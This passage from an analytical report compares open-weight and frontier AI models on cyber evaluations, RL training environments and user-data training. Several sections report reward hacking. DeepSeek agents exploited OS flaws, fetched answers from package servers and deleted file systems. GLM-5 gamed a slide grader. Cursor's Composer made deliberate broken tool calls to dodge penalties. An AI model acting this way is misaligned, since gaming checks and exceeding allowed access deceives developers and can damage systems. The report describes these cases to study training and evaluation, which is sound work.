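Some doublings of the horizon may also be harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. For AI models, tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard as tasks that take 30. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A follower whose horizon had just grown from 3 to 30 minutes would show a short doubling time that it would struggle to sustain.

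METR's method also works less well at the top of the range, where the lead would be most interesting. METR (2026) more than doubled the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more, but only to 31 out of 228, and it regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. In November 2026, METR added much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Until then, it would have been hard to tell whether a leader was at 20 hours or 60, and therefore how far behind a follower was.

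### Short tasks and a 32-step exercise in cybersecurity

The most direct comparison of short and long tasks is in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, for which AISI tested the same followers on both in July 2026. The short tasks were 70 problems that each tested a particular skill, at levels from technical beginner to expert. Each model had five attempts at every problem, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The long task, The Last Ones, was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model normally had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

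On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older, at every level of difficulty. On the network exercise, it only got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. The drop was larger for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which matched Opus 4.5 on the short tasks, a lag of five months, but did worse on the exercise than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the cyber frontier even when it was new.

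This pattern is consistent with long work being harder to copy, but the extra lag is modest. For GLM-5.2, the difference between a four-month lag and a seven-month lag is one Anthropic release.

Later that month, UK AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, tested a stronger follower, Kimi K3 (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). It reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable US models. It completed the exercise in one of ten runs, while the best US models had completed it in six and seven of ten. The testers switched off the US models' system-level safeguards, so the results compare the models' abilities, not what an ordinary customer can get them to do.

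These results allow a rough check of the step-by-step model. For each average, the table shows the constant success rate per step that would produce it and the share of runs that would reach the end at that rate.

| Model | Average step reached | Implied success per step | Predicted completions | Actual completions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | 92% | 8% | none |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 96% | 25% | 1 in 10 |
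| Best US models | 28.5 | 99% | 80% | 6 and 7 in 10 |

A difference of about three and a half points per step is enough to produce the gap between Kimi K3 and the leaders. The models completed the exercise somewhat less often than predicted. This could mean that the later steps are harder, but with only ten runs per model, the shortfall could easily be chance.

The same thing happens within ExploitBench, which tests building attacks from known flaws. Kimi K3 didn't achieve a full exploit on any of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models achieved one on 20 of them on average. The gap looks smaller in the overall scores, which include partial credit. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, compared with 41% for GPT-5.5 in CAISI's earlier tests.

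AISI has since tested frontier models on a harder exercise, Zero Energy. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of these OpenAI models solved it in every run they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released a week before Kimi K3, never did. There is no follower's score to compare yet, though AISI expects to test other developers' models in future. The results show that models can go from never solving a long task to always solving it within a few months, so a lag measured just before such a jump soon goes out of date.

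### Objections to the cyber results

AISI treats the network exercises as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer of them, although it says its other exercises gave broadly similar results. There is even less evidence on Kimi K3, because the way the model was hosted limited which tests the two institutes could run. Its overall cyber score rests on ExploitBench alone. GLM-5.2 scored 21% on that benchmark in CAISI's early July report and 24% in the joint one, so differences of a few points between reports shouldn't carry much weight, though the difference between no full exploits and 20 should.

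A fixed token limit may understate the ability of models that need many tokens to make progress. TheZvi notes in *On Kimi K3* that Moonshot's published scores used maximum effort and typically many more tokens than Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol used in similar tests. A model that uses so many tokens gets less done with 100 million of them, so a higher limit might have raised Kimi K3's average of 17 steps. This explanation fits GLM-5.2 much less well. It reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model, kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. On the short tasks, AISI also tried a limit of 50 million tokens with a larger set of problems, and each follower still matched the same closed models.

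Measured ability also depends on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and budgets an evaluator uses to draw out a model's full ability. METR first tries each new model on a small set of practice tasks, picks the agent software that suits it and fixes spurious failures. AISI did no special tuning for the open-weight models and says it probably underestimates them slightly. A lack of tuning could hurt an unfamiliar model with odd habits more on a long exercise than on a short task, because mishandling a tool does damage each time the model uses it.

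But evaluators underestimate leaders too. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI considered the OpenAI models' results on its hardest exercise a minimum and thought their real abilities were probably greater. Better elicitation would raise scores for both leaders and followers, and nobody has published a test of which would gain more.

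The hardest objection to answer is that a stall can have more than one cause. GLM-5.2 may have stopped at step 11 because it lost track of a long plan, or because it lacked the knowledge of networks that the next step needed. AISI says the progress charts alone can't settle this. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on the short tasks but did worse on the exercise, which suggests that it lacked persistence rather than knowledge. This evidence is weak, because only 8 of the 70 short tasks were at expert level and the missing knowledge could be at that level. Kimi K3's failure to finish any exploit suggests that it does lack some specialist skill. An evaluator could learn more by restarting a stalled model just past the point where it stopped. If the model then finished the exercise, it had been missing one skill, but if it soon stalled again, it had a more general problem.

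### Whether cheap repeated attempts close the gap

A follower's model is often much cheaper to run, so perhaps it can make up for a lower success rate by trying each task several times. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability q, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − q)^n. At Kimi K3's observed success rate of one in ten, 12 attempts give a 72% chance, about the same as one attempt by the best US model.

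That rate comes from one completion in ten runs, though, which is compatible with a true rate of about 0.3% to 45%. A 70% chance of at least one completion could therefore take between three and nearly 500 attempts.

AISI estimates that a run of 100 million tokens costs roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so the actual computing cost may differ. The table shows the cost of a 70% chance of success at the two followers' prices.

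| Chance per run | Runs needed for 70% | Cost at GLM-5.2's price | Cost at DeepSeek V4 Pro's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12 | $552 | $14 |
| 5% | 24 | $1,104 | $29 |
| 1% | 120 | $5,520 | $143 |

The argument fails at GLM-5.2's price, because $85 buys fewer than two runs. At DeepSeek's price it buys 71, which would give a 70% chance of at least one success if each run had only a 1.7% chance. Repetition can therefore make up for much of a model's unreliability if the model is as cheap as DeepSeek's and can sometimes do the task.

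It isn't clear that DeepSeek V4 Pro can ever complete The Last Ones. By the time of the Kimi K3 test, only closed models had done so, and on average DeepSeek's model didn't get as far as Sonnet 4.5. It had no successes in ten runs, which is consistent with a success rate of a few percent but also with a rate of zero.

Attempts at the same task aren't independent, which weakens the argument further. METR found that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5, with a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance on every task, five attempts would raise its rate of succeeding at least once from 50% to 97%. If it had a 50% chance only on the mixed third, five attempts would raise that rate from 50% to 66%, and further attempts could add only about one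 percentage point.

Repeated attempts also help only if someone or something can recognise the successful one and the failures do no harm. The network exercise meets both conditions because it has a defined end point, no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Software repairs with good tests nearly meet them, and some evidence supports the argument there. On the SWE-rebench tasks from February, DeepSeek-V3.2 was less consistent than the leaders but solved as many tasks as GPT-5.2 at least once in five attempts. The argument is much less convincing for a legal memo, where picking the best of 12 drafts takes a lawyer, or for an agent that pays invoices, where a failed attempt can do harm.

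Leaders can also repeat their attempts. A model that succeeds seven times in ten has a 91% chance of succeeding at least once in two runs. GPT-6.2 Astra had little need for repeat attempts on AISI's harder exercise, which it solved in all 12 attempts. The median run cost $168 and took about 15 hours, according to Engadget.

None of this matters for tasks that a follower can already do reliably, and there the low price is an advantage. On the short tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $15.17 per task for Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2. In the same comparison, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28.

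### Long work outside cybersecurity

Followers do better on software tasks. Terminal-Bench 2.1 tests agents on command-line tasks, and the evaluation company Vals AI runs every model on it with the same agent software. According to Tom's Hardware, GLM-5.2 nearly tied with Claude Opus 4.7 and trailed Opus 4.8 by about four points, at less than a fifth of the cost per test. GLM-5.2 came out less than three weeks after Opus 4.8, so on this test the follower was close to Anthropic's newest Opus model.

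Kimi K3's strength in coding seems to extend to longer work. Moonshot's published results include ProgramBench and SWE-Marathon, which test larger and longer coding tasks. These are more informative than most benchmarks, according to scaling01, but Moonshot selected and ran the tests itself.

On CAISI's private test, where a model has to rewrite a whole program, GLM-5.2 was 19 points behind Opus 4.8, a much larger gap than on Terminal-Bench. Both tests involve long software work, so length can't be the only explanation. Terminal-Bench is public, so developers can practise for it, but the two tests also involve different tasks. GLM-5.3's second place on the independent FrontierSWE benchmark suggests that at least one follower can handle large projects it didn't choose.

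Users report that followers' agents have become more persistent. In *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model*, TheZvi quotes the commentator Teortaxes, who called GLM-5.2 the first Chinese agent he had seen that could really work towards one goal for hours. The previous version, GLM-5.1, built a Linux desktop in eight hours, according to The Decoder. Both are weak evidence, because Teortaxes is an enthusiast for Chinese models and the desktop was a demonstration. They also describe how long the agent worked, whereas METR's horizon is based on how long a task would take a skilled person. An agent could spend eight hours on what METR would count as a two-hour task.

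Most office work is messier than any of these tests. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their success rate drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic scoring. Followers might lag further in such work, because when they have no teacher model to learn from, they can't easily use reinforcement learning instead. But the same difficulty holds back the leaders. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that even in METR's newest tests, models were weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. Leaders may not yet have much of an advantage for followers to copy in such work.

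## Private training environments

Agents learn long tasks largely by practising in reinforcement-learning environments, which are simulated tasks with tools and an automatic grader. Leading developers build or buy many of these environments and keep them private, so the resulting skills might be unusually hard for a follower to copy.

### A software repair as a training task

*Envs-FORGE* (2026) divides a task for a terminal agent into five parts: an instruction, starting files, a reference solution, a set of tests and an environment where the agent can run programs. Suppose the instruction is to fix a calendar program that gives the wrong date in leap years. The starting files are the program's code just before its maintainers fixed the fault, and the reference solution is their fix. The agent can read files, edit them and run commands. When it stops, a grader runs the tests and gives a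 reward of 1 if they all pass and 0 if any fail.

Some of the tests fail on the faulty code and should pass after the repair. The others already pass and should keep passing, which catches a repair that breaks something else. According to its technical report *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek checks such tasks automatically by applying the maintainers' own fix. It keeps a task only if the fix makes at least one failing test pass and no passing test fail.

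Changing one part of a task usually means changing the others. If someone makes the calendar task harder by requiring the program to reject impossible dates as well, a model that ignores the new requirement will still get full marks on the old tests.

### One training step

The model attempts the repair several times, each time from a fresh copy of the files. It chooses its words partly at random, so the attempts differ. Suppose two of eight attempts pass. DeepSeek and Z.ai both use versions of group relative policy optimization, a method that compares each attempt with the average of its group:

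advantage = reward − average reward in the group

The average here is 0.25, so each successful attempt has an advantage of +0.75 and each failed one −0.25. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make the tokens in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely. A larger advantage leads to a larger adjustment, up to a limit that stops any single step from changing the model too much. Z.ai includes only the model's own text in the calculation, not the tools' output, according to its report *GLM-5* (2026).

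Each attempt gets a single grade, so training reinforces a pointless detour in a successful attempt as much as the edit that fixed the fault. It takes many attempts at many tasks to distinguish the useful steps.

If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing, so tasks have to be easy enough for the model to solve sometimes. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment vendors and AI developers for Epoch AI's newsletter, and several wanted the model to succeed at least 2 or 3% of the time. At a 2% success rate, a group of 64 attempts has a 73% chance of containing at least one success, compared with 6% at a 0.1% success rate. A task designed for a leader's model may teach a weaker model almost nothing, even if a follower obtains it.

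### What tasks cost

The people Barber and Denain interviewed gave these rough prices, apart from the price for a simple website, which comes from SemiAnalysis:

| Item | Reported price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Replica of a simple website | about $20,000 |
| Faithful replica of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| Vendor contract | often six or seven figures per quarter |
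| Exclusive rights | 4 to 5 times the non-exclusive price |

A software repair task is relatively cheap to set up because the code already exists. A website replica costs more but can support hundreds of tasks. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI bought hundreds of these replicas to develop ChatGPT Agent and can reuse them for later models. At $20,000 each, they would cost between $4 million and $20 million in total, which is little for a company of OpenAI's size.

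Much of the difficulty is managing people. One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts was fairly easy but supervising them and checking their work was hard. A researcher worried about contractors who get a language model to do the job. Dataconomy reports that OpenAI's Sherwin Wu has noted a shortage of specialist startups that can keep up with the leading developers' needs.

Training a model on a task can cost more in computing power than buying the task. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) assumed 64 attempts per task, each using 500,000 tokens at $15 per million. The computing cost is then $480 per task for one training run, or $2,400 if the developer uses the task in five runs. They concluded that buying $100 tasks would be a false economy and predicted that developers would be paying a few thousand dollars per task within about a year.

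Erdil and colleagues had an interest in that conclusion because their company, Mechanize, sells training tasks. The $15 is the price xAI charged customers for Grok 4's output. They treat it as the income xAI gives up by training instead of selling, but a developer with spare chips would pay only the running cost, which is presumably lower. Most of the task prices that Barber and Denain later heard were below the predicted level.

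Total spending is harder to establish. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report in The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. They put OpenAI's projected 2026 spending on computing power for research and development at around $19 billion, about double the 2025 figure. Both figures are for planned spending. The market seems to be growing fast. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, the host says she thinks one vendor's annualized revenue went from $1 billion to $2 billion in about four months, though this may include other products.

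### Graders that models can fool

A grader rewards any solution that passes its tests. If the calendar program's files include the project's later history, the model can copy the maintainers' fix and get full marks, and training then makes it more likely to look up the answer next time. Researchers call this reward hacking. The people Barber and Denain interviewed consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality in an environment, and one founder said achieving this took many rounds of checking.

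More capable models find less obvious loopholes. DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) that its agents exploited recently disclosed flaws in the operating system and got answers from servers that distribute software packages. Some agents deleted the whole file system. DeepSeek now restricts what each agent can reach on the network and counts any crash an agent causes as a failed attempt.

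Z.ai had a similar problem with presentation slides, which have no simple test of success. *GLM-5* describes a grader that combined rules about the page's code, measurements of the finished layout and checks on its appearance. The model learned to cut off text that didn't fit and to manipulate the spacing, so Z.ai rewrote the part that measured the layout. The share of pages with the correct shape rose from 40% to 92%, and in 67.5% of comparisons human raters preferred GLM-5's slides to those of GLM-4.5. The two models differ in other ways, so the grader may not explain all of that preference, but followers can evidently build useful graders for work that is partly a matter of taste.

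*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that checking an agent's behaviour often limits training more than the model's raw ability does. If so, a developer's most valuable asset may be its experience of which graders failed and why.

### Why environments might resist copying

A follower that queries a leader's agent can collect finished repairs, but it can't see which tasks the agent trained on, what the graders checked or how many attempts failed. Distillation therefore gives it some results of the training without the means to continue it. Some developers pay extra for exclusive rights to environments, and one founder told Barber and Denain that developers had recently moved substantially more of the work in-house. Doing the work in-house saves them the vendor's margin and keeps their training priorities confidential.

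But a follower doesn't need the leader's own environments if it can find others that teach the same skills.

Followers can buy training tasks from the leader's own vendors if the tasks were sold without exclusive rights and if export rules and the vendor's policy allow the sale. In *Open models recap*, Lambert recalls that Chinese developers seemed to use surprisingly little outside data when he and Florian Brand visited in April 2026. By July he was hearing of new data companies in China and of developers wanting to buy. Brand thinks the developers may get the same material later and at a discount, though he doubts that they told their visitors everything. Z.ai, for one, had been using outside vendors for mathematics and science problems since at least February.

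Public collections are another source of environments. Prime Intellect, where Brand works, opened its Environments Hub on 27 August 2025 to serve developers outside the few frontier companies, according to TBPN Digest's *Prime Intellect launches RL environment hub to make reinforcement learning accessible* (2025). The company has offered bounties for environments based on textbook questions, AI research tasks and prominent benchmarks. Training on the benchmark environments is likely to raise benchmark scores more than general ability. Quality also varies across the industry, and one researcher complained to Barber and Denain that many website clones are too buggy to be useful for training.

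### Environments that models build

Followers now rely most on automatic generation. These are the numbers of tasks that three Chinese developers of open-weight models have reported, with Xiaomi's figures coming from its *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026):

| Model | Software | Search | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (December 2025) | 24,667 | 50,275 | 4,417 general, 5,908 with a code notebook |
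| MiMo-V2-Flash (January 2026) | 30,000 | 150,000 | 50,000 general |
| GLM-5 (February 2026) | over 10,000, plus thousands of terminal tasks | no figure | slides, no figure |

According to *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026), the reports on Kimi K2 and MiniMax M2 also describe synthetic data as central to agent training, but the models' developers have not released the data or explained in detail how they made it.

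DeepSeek's 4,417 general tasks come from 1,827 environments that a model built. One task asks for a three-day trip from Hangzhou that never repeats a city, hotel or restaurant, with spending limits that depend on the price of the second night's hotel. Finding a valid trip takes a long search, but checking one is quick. To build a task like this, the model gathers data on hotels and restaurants, writes tools for searching it, and then writes an easy task with a solution and a checking program. It makes the task harder in stages and corrects the solution or the checker whenever they disagree. When DeepSeek tested 50 of these tasks, the model that had generated them solved 12% at the first attempt, and GPT-5 solved 62%.

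These methods can remove solvable tasks along with impossible ones. DeepSeek, for example, kept only tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts, which excluded solvable tasks that were too hard for the model. Z.ai partly avoided this in mathematics and science by using leaders' models. It kept some problems that GLM-4.7 always failed but that stronger models, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, could solve.

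By September 2026 DeepSeek had automated most of the checking as well. For a coding task, one agent chooses a starting point in a real project, another sets up the files and tests, and several more attempt the task. An inspector agent looks for errors and loopholes, and a repair agent fixes them. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, the company says it used no new training algorithms and credits better data and environments with "essentially all" of the gains from this stage of training. The table shows DeepSeek's own test results in per cent.

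| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Terminal-Bench 3.0 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | AutomationBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82.7 | 7.6 | 7.0 | 37.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 90.6 | 30.0 | 31.2 | 54.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 88.3 | 17.7 | 12.6 | 46.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.8 | 34.4 | 39.9 | 45.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.1 | 43.3 | 51.8 | 50.3 |

DeepSeek's new model is 4 points behind GPT-5.6 Sol on Terminal-Bench 3.0, while its predecessor was about 27 points behind. But the new model has almost twice as many parameters and different pre-training data, so the comparison doesn't show how much the training environments contributed. The new model was ahead of Opus 5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 but well behind it on versions 3.0 and 4.0. Automatically generated practice might prepare a model best for tests that developers already know, or the newer versions may just be harder and leave more room for a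 gap.

Some followers also keep their training environments private. *Agent World Model* (2026) points out that neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba's Qwen team had released its environments or the software that generates them. In response, the paper's research team published a system that had produced 1,000 environments.

### Whether practice carries over to unseen tasks

Substitute environments are useful only if a model can apply what it learns in them elsewhere. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) distinguishes new tasks in a familiar environment from new environments with different tools and background knowledge. Working in a customer's office is closer to the second case.

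The best-controlled evidence comes from *RLVE* (2025), which trained four models on nested sets of 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments, with everything else the same. Every model did better on 50 held-out environments when it had trained on more environments. Variety therefore helped by itself, but these environments were reasoning problems, which are much simpler than the range of software used in an office.

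DeepSeek took a version of V3.2 that had not yet been through reinforcement learning and trained it only on the synthetic general agent tasks. The model's scores rose substantially on three tool-use benchmarks whose environments it had never practised in. An earlier model that had practised only on code and search did not improve on those benchmarks. This suggests that skill carries over from one set of tools to another, but not from programming to everything else.

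Xiaomi reports the opposite, that large-scale practice on code alone improved other agent tasks, mathematics and general reasoning. The two companies used different models and tests, and each was reporting on its own work, so it isn't clear which result is more typical. A follower can avoid the choice by generating many kinds of task, as both companies now do.

Academic results are encouraging, with some reservations. In *QUEST* (2026), a group at Ohio State University trained research agents entirely on synthetic tasks and reports that the largest approached or beat closed agents on eight benchmarks. In *EnvScaler* (2026), fine-tuning on transcripts from synthetic environments gave large gains, and reinforcement learning added more. Small models benefited less because unreliable rewards misled them more easily, and what they learned carried over poorly to unseen environments.

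### Environments or computing power

If followers can generate environments, paying for enough training in them may be harder. DeepSeek took this view in December 2025, when it listed too little computing power for the later stages of training among the main weaknesses of open models. For V3.2, it raised its budget for those stages to more than 10% of the cost of pre-training and found that scores kept improving as the budget grew. In September 2026, it reported continued gains from longer training on several coding benchmarks. It measured the extra training in steps rather than dollars, so the results don't show how much another point costs. They also don't show when the gains would stop.

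A rough calculation suggests that followers may train far less on each task than leaders do. If pre-training V3.2 cost about as much as the $5.6 million DeepSeek quoted for training V3, 10% of that is $560,000. Spread over 85,000 agent tasks, this comes to about $7 per task, compared with the $480 per run that Erdil and colleagues estimated for a frontier developer. The true figure could be higher, because the budget exceeded 10%, or lower, because the budget also paid for training on other kinds of problem. Even if $7 is ten times too low, DeepSeek was training far less on each task.

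At $200 to $2,000 each, 85,000 tasks would have cost $17 million to $170 million, several times the quoted cost of training V3. Without automatic generation, environments would have been the scarcer input for DeepSeek. Cheap tasks also make more sense at this level of spending, because a poor one wastes only a few dollars of computing power.

Practicing in generated environments still costs money. Training V4.1-Flash took millions of simulated computers running at once. DeepSeek fits over 2,500 on one physical machine, so each million needs about 400 machines. The chips that run and update the model are separate and probably cost much more, and most followers face the roughly tenfold disadvantage in computing power that Epoch AI describes. Large-scale reinforcement learning is also hard to set up, and one vendor told Barber and Denain that trailing developers were more interested in fine-tuning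 on successful transcripts.

For software repair and other work that a program can check, computing power therefore looks scarcer than environments. Leaders can get more from good environments because they can run more attempts, but a lack of environments is unlikely to hold back a competent follower for long.

The argument that training environments are scarce is stronger for business software and specialist work, where grading may need an expert's judgement and only the software's owner knows exactly how it behaves. Anthropic works with Benchling on biology software, and OpenAI works with Shopify and Stripe on shopping. Barber and Denain think such partners probably often help to build training tasks, which would give leaders material that followers can't easily generate. But this advantage isn't secure. DeepSeek trains on imitations of commercial software, and by its own measurements V4.1-Flash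 beat Opus 5 on the public tasks of AutomationBench, a test of general agent work.

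## Data from users

A generated training environment can imitate a computer fairly well, but imitating the person who gives the instructions is much harder. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, call this the greatest difficulty in simulating a coding agent's work. Their company, Cursor, makes an AI code editor, so it can train on what its customers do. If models learn things from customer data that they can't learn from simulations, a follower needs customers as well as chips and staff.

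This supposed advantage is called the user-data flywheel. People use a product, their reactions help the developer train a better model, and that model attracts more people, who supply more reactions.

### What users' behaviour can teach

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to stop a website from logging people out too soon. The agent edits three files. She complains that one edit broke the password page, the agent repairs it, and she clicks the thumbs-up button. A week later, two of the three edits are still in the code.

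Conversations with users show what people ask for, in their own terse and ambiguous words. A user's complaint is probably the most useful part of a conversation, because it contains information the model lacked. Most of the rest is the model's own output, and training on that can't improve the model much.

A thumbs-up shows that a user was pleased at that moment. A developer can easily turn these ratings into training rewards, but users can be pleased with a wrong answer.

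Whether the edits stay in the user's work is a better indication of what she wanted. But this signal arrives late, and only a developer whose software runs where the work ends up can see it. The maker of a code editor can, but a company that only sells answers to other companies' software usually can't. The signal is also noisy, because people keep faulty code without noticing and delete good code when their plans change. An abandoned session is even more ambiguous, since the user may have given up or may have got what she needed.

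Developers can also use real sessions to test their models. According to Epoch AI, Cursor's internal benchmark, CursorBench, consists of ambiguous, multi-file tasks from real sessions. A developer with such a test can see which of its models suits its customers better, even if it never trains on their data.

### Live training at Cursor

Cursor has described its methods in unusual detail. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and offers it as a suggestion. As Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains, Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor rewards it according to whether users accept what it shows them. Suppose Cursor wants Tab to show only suggestions with at least a 25% chance of acceptance. It can give a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, then

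expected reward = 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance is worth 0.15 on average. One with a 10% chance is worth −0.15, so the model does better to show nothing. (The reward Cursor really uses also takes account of a suggestion's size and of possible edits elsewhere in the code.)

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Users got roughly the same help with fewer interruptions. If they had accepted a quarter of suggestions before, the number they rejected fell by about 28%. Timing suggestions well is a skill that is hard to learn without users, but it is different from being better at programming.

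Cursor retrains Composer, its agent for whole tasks, in cycles of about five hours. In each cycle, it collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version, converts their reactions into rewards, updates the model, checks it against internal tests and releases it. In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

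This test is the best published measurement of the flywheel's middle step, and the effect is small. Cursor ran the test itself, gave no margins of error, and did not compare the result with what the same computing power would have achieved on simulated tasks.

The method works best on users' reactions to the model's current version, because the update depends on how likely that version was to act as it did. An old log of another company's users is therefore a poor substitute. Tab's cycle takes up to two hours, and Tab handles about 33 million requests in that time. A rival with 1% of the traffic would need more than eight days to collect that many, so it would have to learn more slowly or from noisier data.

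Composer also learned to cheat. Cursor at first discarded any example in which the model called a tool incorrectly, and Composer began making broken calls on purpose when it was likely to fail. Later it started asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Cursor noticed the editing rate falling and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users expose cheating better than a simulated grader, which seems right for failures that users notice.

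### What developers may train on

Most large developers can train on what individuals type. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) examined six US developers and found that all of them trained on users' chats by default, and some offered no way to opt out. Anthropic had only just joined them. Claude's users previously had to opt in to training and now have to opt out if they don't want it (Wheeler, 2025, *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*). Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* extended the storage period from 30 days to five years for people who allow training. The changes also cover sessions with its coding agent.

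The details of data policies affect how much data a developer gets. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, if a user who has opted out of training rates an answer, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation. GitHub began training on individual Copilot users' prompts, code snippets and accepted suggestions on 24 April 2026, unless they opted out. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) allow it to share this data with its owner, Microsoft, but not with outside model developers for their own training.

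Chinese developers have similar terms. *Does DeepSeek Train on API Data?*, a post by the blogger cncsmonster, quotes terms that let DeepSeek use people's conversations to improve its technology unless they turn off a setting called "Improve the model for everyone". In Kimi's *Data Usage and Sharing*, Moonshot promises that opting out will exclude a user's past conversations as well as new ones, whereas OpenAI's opt-out covers only new ones.

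OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub don't train on business customers' data by default, and Google promises not to train on data from its Workspace office software without the customer's permission. The US leaders therefore can't freely train on much of the most valuable work done with their models, such as long projects inside large companies. Their consumer products still supply plenty of conversations, but a model may learn less from these about auditing accounts or maintaining a bank's software.

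A developer that collects too much user data can also lose the data it already has. In July 2026, a security researcher found that SpaceXAI's coding agent, Grok Build, was uploading far more of customers' code than its tasks required. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) reports that the company promised to delete all the user data it had received up to then.

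### How much another user adds

More users give a developer a lasting advantage only if the extra data keeps improving the model and rivals can't buy or generate a substitute. The standard economic model comes from Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright's *Data-enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage* (2023), in which two firms compete on price and each firm's product improves as it serves more customers. While the learning curve is steep, each sale brings in data as well as revenue, so the leader can afford low prices to keep its customers. Once the curve flattens, more customers barely improve the leader's product, and a follower can catch up.

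Hagiu and Wright also distinguish learning across users, where one customer's data improves the product for everyone, from learning within a user, where it improves the product for that customer. Learning within a user can make customers reluctant to leave even when it doesn't improve the product's general ability. A coding agent that has learned one company's conventions would be an example, and Jackson and colleagues say Cursor is exploring this sort of specialisation.

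The evidence on returns to data comes mainly from older kinds of prediction. *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance* (Bajari et al., 2019) found that a longer sales history for a product improved Amazon's sales forecasts for it, with diminishing gains. Adding more products to the data made little difference in most categories. Forecasting sales is very different from writing software, and nobody seems to have published a comparable estimate of how language models improve with more user data.

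Simple statistics give some reason to expect diminishing returns there too. Suppose Composer's users kept half its edits before a 2.28% relative increase raised the share to 51.1%. An A/B test would need about 30,000 edits in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that change, or more if each user contributes many edits. It would need about 3 million to detect a gain one-tenth as large. A fairly small service can therefore find large improvements, and a huge service's extra traffic mostly helps it find tiny ones. Rare problems are an exception, because a small service may never see a fault that appears once in 10 million sessions.

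GitHub's experience also suggests that the first users matter most. Before using its customers' data, GitHub trained on interactions from Microsoft employees. Its announcement reports "meaningful improvements", including higher acceptance rates in several programming languages, but gives no figures to support the claim. If one company's staff can supply enough data for a noticeable gain, Alibaba or any other follower with thousands of programmers could presumably do the same.

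A data flywheel can also work but be weak. Suppose that 10% more users make a product 1% better, and that a 1% improvement attracts 2% more users. Those 2% then attract another 0.4%, and so on, until total growth levels off at 12.5%. Growth would sustain itself only if each round of new users attracted another round at least as large.

No developer has shown that data from users makes a capability hard to copy. Cursor's annualised revenue rose from $2 billion in February 2026 to $3 billion by the end of April, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX bets $60 billion on Cursor to catch OpenAI and Anthropic*. But Cursor had relied mainly on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so its own training can't explain much of that growth.

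### When users approve of the wrong thing

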